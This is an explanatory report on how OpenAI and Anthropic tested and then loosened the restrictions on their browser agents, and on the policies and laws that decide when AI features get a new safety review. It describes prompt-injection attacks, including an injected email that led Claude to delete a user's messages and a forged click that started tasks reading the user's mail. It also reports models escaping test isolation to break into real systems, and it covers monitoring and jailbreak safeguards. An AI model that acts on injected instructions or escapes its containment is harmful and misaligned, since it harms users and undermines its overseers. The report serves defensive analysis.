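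### Ranges and worst-case bounds

Expected loss works well when failures are frequent, small and mostly unrelated, and when the developer has measured the terms. If a term is very uncertain, a range shows this better than a single figure. In the worked example, if the assistant with email might encounter 1,000 to 100,000 hidden instructions a month, its expected monthly loss is between $200 and $20,000. When several terms are uncertain, combining all the highest values exaggerates the risk. An analyst can instead use a computer to draw a value for each term, calculate the loss, repeat this thousands of times, and report the spread of the results.

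A test in which every attack fails also leaves a range of possible success rates. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 5 per cent. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browsing scenarios, so the upper limit was about 2.3 per cent. If an assistant faced 10,000 such attacks a month, up to 230 could succeed. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, so a cleverer attacker could succeed more often.

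A worst-case bound, or estimate of the blast radius, is better when a loss would be irreversible or too large to absorb, or when one failure could affect many users at once. For the assistant with email access, the bound would include every message in the mailbox of every user who opens the poisoned page. The reviewer can calculate this without knowing how often attacks occur or how well the model resists them.

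The worst-case bound can be too coarse to guide a decision, because almost any agent with broad access could do terrible damage. For a feature like the image-editing button on X, the reviewer needs to estimate exposure instead, even if the estimate is only a range.

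## What did OpenAI and Anthropic check before they launched browser agents?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an agent that could operate a web browser for its user. Both companies knew that prompt injection had no complete fix, and both published some of the tests they had run. They restricted the agents at first, then loosened some restrictions over the following year.

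### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined two earlier products. Deep research gathered material from many web pages and wrote reports, and Operator clicked and typed in a browser on a remote computer. The new agent could also run code in a terminal and connect to services such as Google Drive.

OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that prompt injection could do more harm than in its previous launches because the agent had more tools available at once.

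The card compares how often the agent resisted injected instructions with how often two versions of Operator did, one based on GPT-4o and one on OpenAI's o3 model. The table shows the results.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring injected instructions, text browser | 99.5% | not given | not given |
| Ignoring injected instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
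| Protecting data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Protecting data the agent would have to fetch | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The 99.5 per cent figure comes from synthetic examples in a browser that gives the model a page's text. The agent did worse in the visual browser, which OpenAI tested with scenarios that people had found while playing the attacker.

The data-theft results are the most worrying. When the agent had to fetch the data, attacks succeeded 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for Operator with o3. The new product was more vulnerable than its predecessor in this test, and attackers could steal more from it, so both the chance of failure and the loss per failure in the expected-loss formula went up. OpenAI did not say how many cases each test contained, so some of the difference could be chance. The gap for data already in the conversation, 22 against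 20 per cent, is especially small.

All these figures describe the model without its other safeguards. OpenAI also ran automated monitors and filters, which it could update quickly when it learned of a new attack, but it reported no results for the complete system. Before launch, several outside security organisations also attacked the agent, focusing on data theft. OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason to keep the attacks secret, but publishing an overall success rate would have helped attackers little.

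The card also covers flaws that need no attacker. On SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions, the agent gave wrong answers 7.9 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent for o3 with web access. On questions about people, the rates were 4.3 per cent for the agent and 2.4 per cent for o3. OpenAI suspected that some of the SimpleQA errors were faults in its grading, which the agent's more thorough research had exposed, but it didn't offer this explanation for the questions about people.

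The agent also refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, less often than Operator with o3 had (89 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent). After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to test for sycophancy before launches. The card's standard safety evaluations do not include such a test, though the company may have run one without publishing it.

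### The restrictions at launch

OpenAI responded to the injection risk with several restrictions:

- **Memory:** the agent could not use ChatGPT's memory, so injected text could not steal data from it.
- **Network access:** the terminal could download only images, certain datasets such as official government data, and related information.
- **Confirmations:** OpenAI trained the agent to ask before actions such as buying something or sending an email.
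- **Watch mode:** when the agent was using a sensitive site, such as the user's email or bank, it paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

Turning memory off was sensible because researchers had often leaked data through ChatGPT's memory. Like the network limit, it worked even if an attacker fully controlled the model. But the agent's browser could still open pages and fill in forms, and OpenAI relied more on confirmations and supervision for those actions.

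In testing, the agent asked for confirmation before acting in every test that involved a financial transaction or a change to someone's permissions, and in 99.9 per cent of those that involved an important message. Across all relevant actions it asked 91 per cent of the time, which OpenAI considered an underestimate.

However, OpenAI reported these tests under the risk that the agent makes a mistake, and its description doesn't mention attacks. The model had learned to ask, so an attacker could try to talk it out of asking. A rate of 100 per cent on ordinary tasks doesn't show that a hijacked agent would still ask.

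OpenAI also tested the agent by hand on eight tasks in which it might reveal sensitive data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight. With so few tests, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 31 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### How OpenAI loosened the restrictions

OpenAI described the memory, network and watch-mode restrictions as launch settings that it might revisit. A year later it replaced the product with a new agent, ChatGPT Work, which it introduced on 9 July 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now sends users to ChatGPT Work but still lists watch mode among the old agent's safeguards. OpenAI therefore seems to have ended close supervision by moving people to a different product rather than by changing the old one.

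The new agent's browser was also restricted at first. In July, it could visit only public websites, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. On 25 August, OpenAI let Plus and Pro subscribers use it on some sites that require a login, and told them they could hand over a task and "step away while it keeps working", which Watch mode had been designed to prevent.

Other protections took its place. According to a later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT asks by default before it visits a new website. A second model checks login requests for signs of phishing, and the main model never sees the password. ChatGPT still asks for confirmation before it makes a payment or does anything else that is hard to reverse.

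These safeguards help, but once the user has approved a site and signed in, the agent can read it without anyone watching. The agent can also stay logged in for later tasks.

Memory also came back. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) lists it among the new agent's components. It may have returned earlier, in the old product. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public database of agents, notes that memory was off at launch but lists access to stored memories and past chats.

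It is less clear what happened to the network limits. Simon Willison found all three parts of his "lethal trifecta" in ChatGPT Work, including a way to send data to an attacker, according to a summary of his post (news.baeke.info, 2026).

Since 25 August, OpenAI has also let Plus and Pro users set up tasks that start automatically when a Gmail message arrives. Anyone who knows such a user's address may therefore be able to send the agent text whenever they choose, even while the user is asleep. The agent still waits for the user before taking actions that need approval.

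The stated evidence for all this is thin. OpenAI says that it tests the cloud browser for prompt injection, phishing and unintended actions, and that some risk remains, but it gives no figures in that statement. Willison complained in August that the company had not explained how ChatGPT Work resists prompt injection.

OpenAI had published tests of GPT-5.6, the model family that ChatGPT Work used at the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports better resistance to direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model. An attack through a web page that the model reads is indirect injection. OpenAI does not appear to have cited these tests as its reason for relaxing the restrictions.

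OpenAI did give a reason for one related change. In September 2026, it stopped asking for permission each time ChatGPT used newly connected health data, unless the user had chosen otherwise or the action was sensitive. It said more than 70 per cent of the feature's users had already chosen to work that way. That figure shows what users find convenient, but does not measure how often the data might leak.

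OpenAI may well have good results that it has not published, and its models and link checks had improved considerably since 2025. But outsiders have a figure of 67 per cent for a restricted agent and no comparable figure for its less restricted successor. For users who wanted to avoid the risk altogether, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* offered Lockdown Mode, which switched agent mode off.

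### The Claude for Chrome pilot, August 2025

Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, on 26 August 2025. It is a browser agent that runs as an extension in the user's own browser. OpenAI's agent had a separate browser in which the user had to sign in to each site, but Claude could use any account the user was already signed in to. A successful attack could therefore reach a lot of data from the first day.

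Anthropic tested the extension with 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that 23.6 per cent succeeded without safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. In one test, Claude was processing a user's inbox and came across an email claiming that messages had to be deleted for security reasons. Claude deleted the user's messages without asking.

The lower figure, 11.2 per cent, cannot be a simple count of the 123 attacks, because no whole number out of 123 gives that percentage. Anthropic may have run each attack several times.

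Both figures apply to a mode in which Claude acted without human intervention, which Anthropic did not recommend. By default, users decided which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic also limited the pilot to 1,000 invited users so that few people would be exposed while it improved the defences.

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate". He could hardly imagine releasing such a product without complete protection, and he doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risk. He also thought Anthropic had been more open about the dangers than anyone else.

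His objection is strong for an agent that reads email, since an attacker can send as many messages as they like. If each message had an independent 11.2 per cent chance of succeeding, at least one in a batch of ten would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. The objection is weaker for the pilot, which used stricter settings and involved few people. The pilot was defensible if Anthropic was willing to hold the product back until the figures improved.

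### From the pilot to general release

The figures improved, and Anthropic widened access in stages. It moved the extension to a beta for everyone on its Max plan in November 2025 and for all paid plans on 18 December, according to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*. General release followed in the second half of 2026. The table shows the test results Anthropic published at the three main stages.

| Stage | Attacks used | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
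|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 123 attacks in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Max plan, November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% (Opus 4.5) | 1.4% (Opus 4.5) |
| General release, 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 3.8% (Opus 5) | 0% (Opus 5) |

The rows can't be compared with each other because Anthropic changed the attacks as well as the product, so the last column doesn't show a steady fall from 11.2 per cent to zero.

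In November, Anthropic made a fairer comparison by testing the old and new safeguards against the same attacker. The old safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.8 to 10.7 per cent, a cut of less than a quarter, whereas they had halved the rate in the pilot's test. The new safeguards reduced Sonnet 4's rate to 2.0 per cent. Most of the progress that autumn came from the new safeguards, since attacks on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model tested, still succeeded 7.6 per cent of the time with the old ones.

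At general release, Anthropic retired its original test because none of the test's attacks still succeeded against three of its newer models. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* also reports that on the harder test, attacks on an older model, Opus 4.5, succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time with the best safeguards of November 2025. That November, Anthropic had reported 1.4 per cent for the model with its improved safeguards.

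Roughly the same product looked twelve times worse against different attacks. Anthropic had also turned on extended reasoning for Opus 4.5 and replaced the model that graded the results, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, someone who relied on the 1.4 per cent figure in November could have badly underestimated the risk from a skilled attacker.

The results within the harder test are evidence of a real improvement. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8 per cent against Opus 5. With all current safeguards on, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

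Anthropic did not give the number of attacks in this announcement, so readers cannot work out how high the true rates might be. It also counted only attacks that the model encountered, so the rates measure how well the model resists attacks, not how often it encounters them.

Anthropic used these results to justify no longer requiring approval for every action Claude took at general release. A separate classifier program now compares each planned action with what the user asked for and blocks it if the two don't match. This is the default in the extension's side panel when it runs as a Cowork session. Claude still asks before some actions, such as downloading a file.

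In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the classifier would have stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, so replacing human approval with a classifier does not obviously make agents less safe.

However, Anthropic's safety advice conflicts with its marketing. In its announcement, the company promotes the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals. On its safety page, it strongly advises against using the extension on work accounts with sensitive company data, or for finances, legal documents and medical information. Many internal dashboards contain that kind of data.

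### Manifold's forged click

Anthropic's attack tests covered malicious text that Claude reads. In 2026, researchers found another way to control the extension, by imitating the user.

In late April the security company LayerX showed that Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on the claude.ai website, including scripts from other browser extensions. Anthropic responded in May by limiting such commands to nine built-in tasks. A script could no longer give Claude instructions of its own, but three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document.

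Manifold Security, another security company, then found that a script could still start these tasks. The extension began a task when a certain button on claude.ai was clicked, but it never checked whether a person had clicked it. Another extension could create the button and fake the click in six lines of code. The Hacker News (2026) inspected Anthropic's extension and confirmed that the check was missing.

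Manifold rated the flaw on CVSS, a standard ten-point scale for the severity of security flaws. It gave the flaw 7.7 (high) in the default mode, in which the user still had to approve the task. The same flaw scored 9.6 (critical) with the "Act without asking" setting on, because the task then ran without the user's approval.

Manifold classified the attack as prompt injection, but even a model that never made mistakes would not have prevented it. Claude received one of Anthropic's prompts, which the user appeared to have chosen, so it had no reason to refuse. The attack worked with every model the extension offered. Manifold suggested fixing the flaw with one line of code that ignores fake clicks.

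Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and later closed it because LayerX had already reported the same weakness, which Anthropic said "remains open pending a complete fix". Before 9 June, Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved, but the faulty code was still in the version Manifold checked on 7 July. Anthropic had released no fix by 14 July.

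General release came after that. Anthropic's announcement does not mention the flaw, so it is unclear whether the company fixed it first.

Whether the flaw is still there matters because of the new automatic approvals. Manifold's critical rating does not apply to them directly, because they are not the same as "Act without asking", which Anthropic has renamed, according to Hexnode, a device management company. But the classifier checks whether an action matches the user's request, and a forged click creates what looks like a genuine request to read the user's mail. If the flaw remains, the classifier might well approve the action.

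### How the two reviews compare

| | ChatGPT agent | Claude for Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts within reach | Sites and apps the user connected | Accounts already open in the user's browser |
| Injection tests at launch | Model only, broken down by type of attack | Autonomous mode, with and without safeguards |
| Main restrictions at launch | No memory, limited terminal, confirmations, watch mode | Small pilot, site permissions, confirmations |
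| What the company loosened | Memory, and supervision on signed-in sites | Access to the product, and approval of each action |
| Published evidence for loosening | General statement that it tests for injection | Attack tests with the new safeguards switched on |

OpenAI's results give more detail about what an attacker could achieve. They show that the agent was much better at ignoring stray instructions than at protecting data, which an overall rate would have hidden. Anthropic's results come closer to measuring the actual product because they include its safeguards. To estimate the expected loss, a reviewer would need a rate for each kind of harm, measured with all the safeguards on.

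Neither company published a test of how much risk the new feature itself added. In its system card, OpenAI said that having more tools at once could increase the harm, but did not estimate by how much. It compared products that differed in both their models and their tools. It could have isolated the effect of the connectors by repeating its data-theft tests with them on and off.

The companies also did not say what test result would have stopped them from launching. OpenAI's card gives no maximum acceptable success rate for prompt injection, and neither do Anthropic's announcements of the Max plan beta and the general release. Readers can therefore see that Anthropic accepted a 1.4 per cent success rate for Max subscribers, but not whether it would have accepted 5 per cent.

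### How common such disclosure is

Even so, both companies published far more than most of their competitors. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents, up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each, such as its safeguards, test results and known incidents. Of the 240 entries, 135 were empty, including 60 per cent of those for browser agents and 66 per cent of those for business workflow agents.

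Only four of the 30 agents had a system card for the agent itself, not just the model inside it: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Nine developers published capability scores for their agents, often without safety results.

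A model card is a poor substitute for a card about the agent, because it leaves out the agent's tools, memory and permissions. Many companies also build their agents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model's developer can't test every product that might use its model, and the company building the agent may not be able to inspect the model.

The Index measures what developers disclose, not how safe their agents are. Its researchers did not test any agents, and a company may run careful tests without publishing the results. The researchers gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

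The missing information matters most for agents with a lot of freedom. Perplexity's Comet browser gives the user little chance to step in once a task starts, and security researchers found several prompt injection flaws in it in 2025. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

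## Which changes set off a new review under company policies and the law?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tested their browser agents before launch, but a company that gives an existing model a new tool may have no duty to assess the model again. Whether it does depends on its published safety framework and, for the largest developers, on laws in the European Union, California and soon New York. Most of these rules require a new review when a model becomes more capable, and they cover harms far larger than the theft of someone's email.

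### OpenAI: new features count if the harm is large enough

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. OpenAI's examples are:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, including important agents that only its staff use
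- an update or smaller copy of a model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable
- "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as significant new features

The last example could cover memory, browsing or file access, but only under two conditions. The feature has to make OpenAI's earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". The danger also has to be severe and involve biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that leaks a user's invoices does far less harm than that. OpenAI writes that its wider safety work covers smaller harms, but the framework does not specify when that work has to happen.

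When assessing the largest-scale dangers, OpenAI considers tools it hasn't yet given the model. One definition of its top level, Critical, is a model that could make a biological threat from start to finish if connected to the right equipment. OpenAI also tests models with the best supporting software available, and treats the result as a minimum because later software may draw out more capability. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it is less useful for assessing a tolerated flaw, because testing what a model can do at its best doesn't show what it will do when a stranger misleads it.

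OpenAI sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can recommend a launch, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's top management makes the final decision. The advisory group also rules on unclear cases, so OpenAI itself decides whether a new feature is "significant".

OpenAI is now replacing the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced this on 18 August 2026 because an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which gave Astra that rating on 1 September, still cited the 2025 framework, and no replacement seems to have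 appeared since.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That would add a review during training, well before most product features exist.

### Anthropic: a report every few months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires reviews mainly at regular intervals. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, either because the model might sabotage important work or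 because it could automate research. The policy does not list adding a new tool to an existing model as a reason for an extra analysis.

Each Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic launches a feature the day after that date and publishes its next report six months after the last, about seven months could pass before a report covers the feature.

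Anthropic treats changes to its safeguards in a similar way. It promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in a Risk Report, generally in the next report. It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. So Anthropic should consider the risk when it makes a change, but the public may learn of the change months later.

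The Responsible Scaling Policy covers only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defines as harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For other concerns, it refers readers to Anthropic's Usage Policy and research on AI's effects on society. The Usage Policy mainly limits what customers may do with Claude, so it does not determine when Anthropic's engineers must recheck their sandbox. Anthropic does test for ordinary data theft, as it did with Claude for Chrome, but the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require this testing.

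A review also matters less if it cannot delay a launch. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, its commitments to delay have depended on its competitors. For example, Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its rivals at that level have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It can still choose to pause in other cases.

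### Google DeepMind, and Microsoft's ordinary reviews

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026) also concerns severe risks. It centres on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company aims to detect when a model reaches one of these levels at any time in its life, including after release. By that logic, a new tool matters if it helps a model reach such a level, so a connector that merely exposes mailboxes does not. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, concludes that the new version is an improvement but still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

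A company's security, privacy and product reviews usually cover ordinary harms, and they don't depend on how many people might die. Microsoft has long had its engineers map possible attacks as they design software, a practice it calls threat modelling. The 2022 version of its *Responsible AI Standard* requires teams to update an impact assessment at least once a year, when they add an intended use, and before a product moves to a new release stage.

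Microsoft's trigger would apply if an assistant that only summarised web pages started handling email. It might not apply to the image-editing button on X, which added no new use.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers can show they meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code's central rule is that signatories decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk.

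A signatory explains its decision in a Model Report to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. The code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities from access to additional tools, a material change in how AI systems use the model, and a serious incident. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

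These are the clearest triggers for a new feature in any of the AI rules, but companies have some room to interpret them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with the code and with California's law, gives its own examples of when OpenAI would update a report, including when "integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". The code's example requires only a material change in the integrations. Under OpenAI's version, the company therefore has to judge the risk before it does the assessment that is supposed to measure it.

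OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. This check could therefore leave the report unchanged for a model that gained five connectors but no new skills, although the separate example about integrations might still apply.

The harm must again be large. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The account takeovers through Meta's support assistant affected at least 20,225 people, who would have had to lose about $49,000 each on average to reach $1 billion. In a product with 500 million users, an average loss of $2 would reach the same total. OpenAI also counts some autonomous conduct that would be theft if a person did it, so a hijacked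 agent that stole from enough people at once might qualify.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. A company that adds memory or file access without changing the model itself could reasonably argue that it has not modified the model.

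OpenAI's framework comes closest to specifying which changes set off a new review. It lists occasions for lighter tests, including the release of an updated model and any reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. SB 53 makes some of Anthropic's earlier transparency practices mandatory. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for complying with that law and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

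New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A fast report can limit the damage from a bad feature but can't prevent the first incident.

### Management of change in hazardous industries

In 1974, engineers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, without properly checking the design. The pipe failed, and the explosion killed 28 people. Accidents like this led chemical companies to adopt *management of change*, in which they review a modification before they make it.

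In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has required this since 1992 at plants that handle large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals. The rule covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to buildings and other facilities that affect the process. Before making a change, the employer must consider:

1. the technical basis for the change
2. its effect on safety and health
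3. any changes to the operating procedures
4. how long the change will last
5. who has to authorise it

The employer must then inform and train the workers whose jobs the change affects before the process restarts. It must also update any plant safety information and procedures that the change makes out of date. If the modification is large enough to alter the safety information, the employer must do another review before start-up, which includes confirming that the equipment matches its design.

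The only exemption is a "replacement in kind", meaning a new part that meets the same design specification, such as an identical valve. A change that the engineer believes is harmless still needs a review, because the review is meant to find out whether it is. Under the AI frameworks, an assessment usually begins only after someone suspects a severe risk.

Applied to AI, the rule would cover every feature in the earlier cases, because memory, file access and a one-click editing button all change the product's design. When Anthropic was preparing Cowork, the second step would have been the natural time to review open security reports, including the one about leaks through Anthropic's own address. The fourth step would suit restrictions that a company describes as temporary, such as those OpenAI placed on ChatGPT agent at launch.

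AI companies change their products far more often than refineries change their pipes, so a long review for every new button would either slow them down or become a formality. The American rule leaves the depth of the review to the employer, so a company could use a one-page form for small changes. The review can still fail if it misses a part that the change affects, as happened with the 737 MAX. Accidental changes are another serious gap, because the review starts only when somebody proposes a change.

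### When simulated targets turned out to be real

In the summer of 2026, several AI models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet through another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth case. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

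In its September assessment, Anthropic explains that Claude's test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude was also running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, which is standard in tests of what a model can do without them. Removing the safeguards was reasonable as long as the model was isolated, but nobody knew that the connection was open.

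Two other incidents that summer looked similar but had different causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the company's own cases with one reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

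| | Anthropic's tests | UK institute's test | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended access | No internet | Live internet | An isolated environment |
| How the model reached real systems | Misconfigured connection | Access the testers had granted | It got past the isolation controls |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards off | Cyber safeguards off | Reduced |
| Best chance to prevent it | Check the isolation before starting | Review the decision to grant access | Test the isolation against a model this capable |

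None of the company triggers fits Anthropic's cases well. Anthropic's policy calls for an extra analysis when a model is more capable or poses greater risks, but in these cases the network had changed, not the model. The company might have to describe the lapse in its next Risk Report as a departure from its usual safeguards. OpenAI's clause on deployment conditions would not have triggered a review either, because nobody had planned a deployment. The EU code can require an updated report, but only after a serious incident. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines them mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody probably doesn't qualify.

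Even management of change would have missed the misconfiguration at the proposal stage, because nobody proposed it. The check before start-up would have been more likely to catch it. A tester could have had the environment send a harmless request to an outside server and stopped the test if the request arrived. This takes minutes and would work regardless of the model's abilities.

The reviews that did take place came after the break-ins. Anthropic searched its transcripts, assessed Claude's behaviour, and signed an agreement with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR was to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information.

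OpenAI's case shows a weakness in triggers based on capability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required a new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning on models at or above the level of a model called Sol. The system examines every token, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and requires about 20 per cent extra computing. This is a substantial improvement, but it still depends on OpenAI correctly judging whether a model has reached that level.

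### Does EU law cover these tests?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests that went wrong.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models did act on real companies' systems. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial that someone deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation, which describes the UK institute's test better than an accidental connection. The exemption is also harder to rely on if the model was already on sale during the test. It may therefore apply to some incidents and not others.

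By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

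## What should a lab do when the flaw cannot be fixed?

If a review finds a dangerous combination and the flaw has no fix, the lab can hold the launch, remove one element of the combination, contain the system, require approval, release in stages, patch attacks as they appear, or warn users. These measures are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, and most products use several at once.

### Holding the launch

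In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive use.

The tolerated flaw in this case was vulnerability to jailbreaking. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model past its safeguards on many kinds of request. Earlier Claude models had the same flaw, but they were much less useful to a hacker. A stronger model made the flaw more dangerous, just as a new feature can.

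Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to hold the model back, according to a footnote in the system card, which rates the catastrophic risks the policy covers as low. The decision therefore depended on the judgement of Anthropic's managers. They didn't stop all use of the model. Staff had worked with an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review, the first Anthropic had required for any model.

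Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare. The partners used that time to look for vulnerabilities, and by 22 May the model had found more than 10,000 in important software, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. Finding a vulnerability is only the first step in fixing it, however.

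On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Classifiers send requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and admits that some of these requests are harmless. Outside testers working for rewards found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

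Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months Anthropic went from considering no safeguards sufficient to releasing a model to the public. Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after the company filed confidentially to go public. The timing does not prove that money drove the decision, but a company planning to go public has a strong reason to find its safeguards good enough. Governments can also intervene. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic then suspended both Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for three weeks because of a US export control directive.

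Holding back a release makes sense if something will improve during the wait. Here, defenders could repair software and Anthropic could build classifiers. A lab that held back every browser agent until prompt injection was completely fixed might wait forever, so a lab needs to decide at the start what result would end the hold.

### Removing one element

Under Meta's Rule of Two, developers should break up a dangerous combination instead of relying on the model to resist attacks. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this by closing most of the ways data can leave. OpenAI introduced the optional setting for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

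OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting in which ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests to outside sites. It cannot download files for analysis, and it may not show images in ordinary replies. Deep research and agent mode are off. Hidden instructions can still enter the conversation and spoil an answer, but a hijacked model has far fewer ways to send anything to the attacker.

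Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, liked the design because ordinary software enforces the limits. If another AI model enforced them, an attacker might be able to fool it too.

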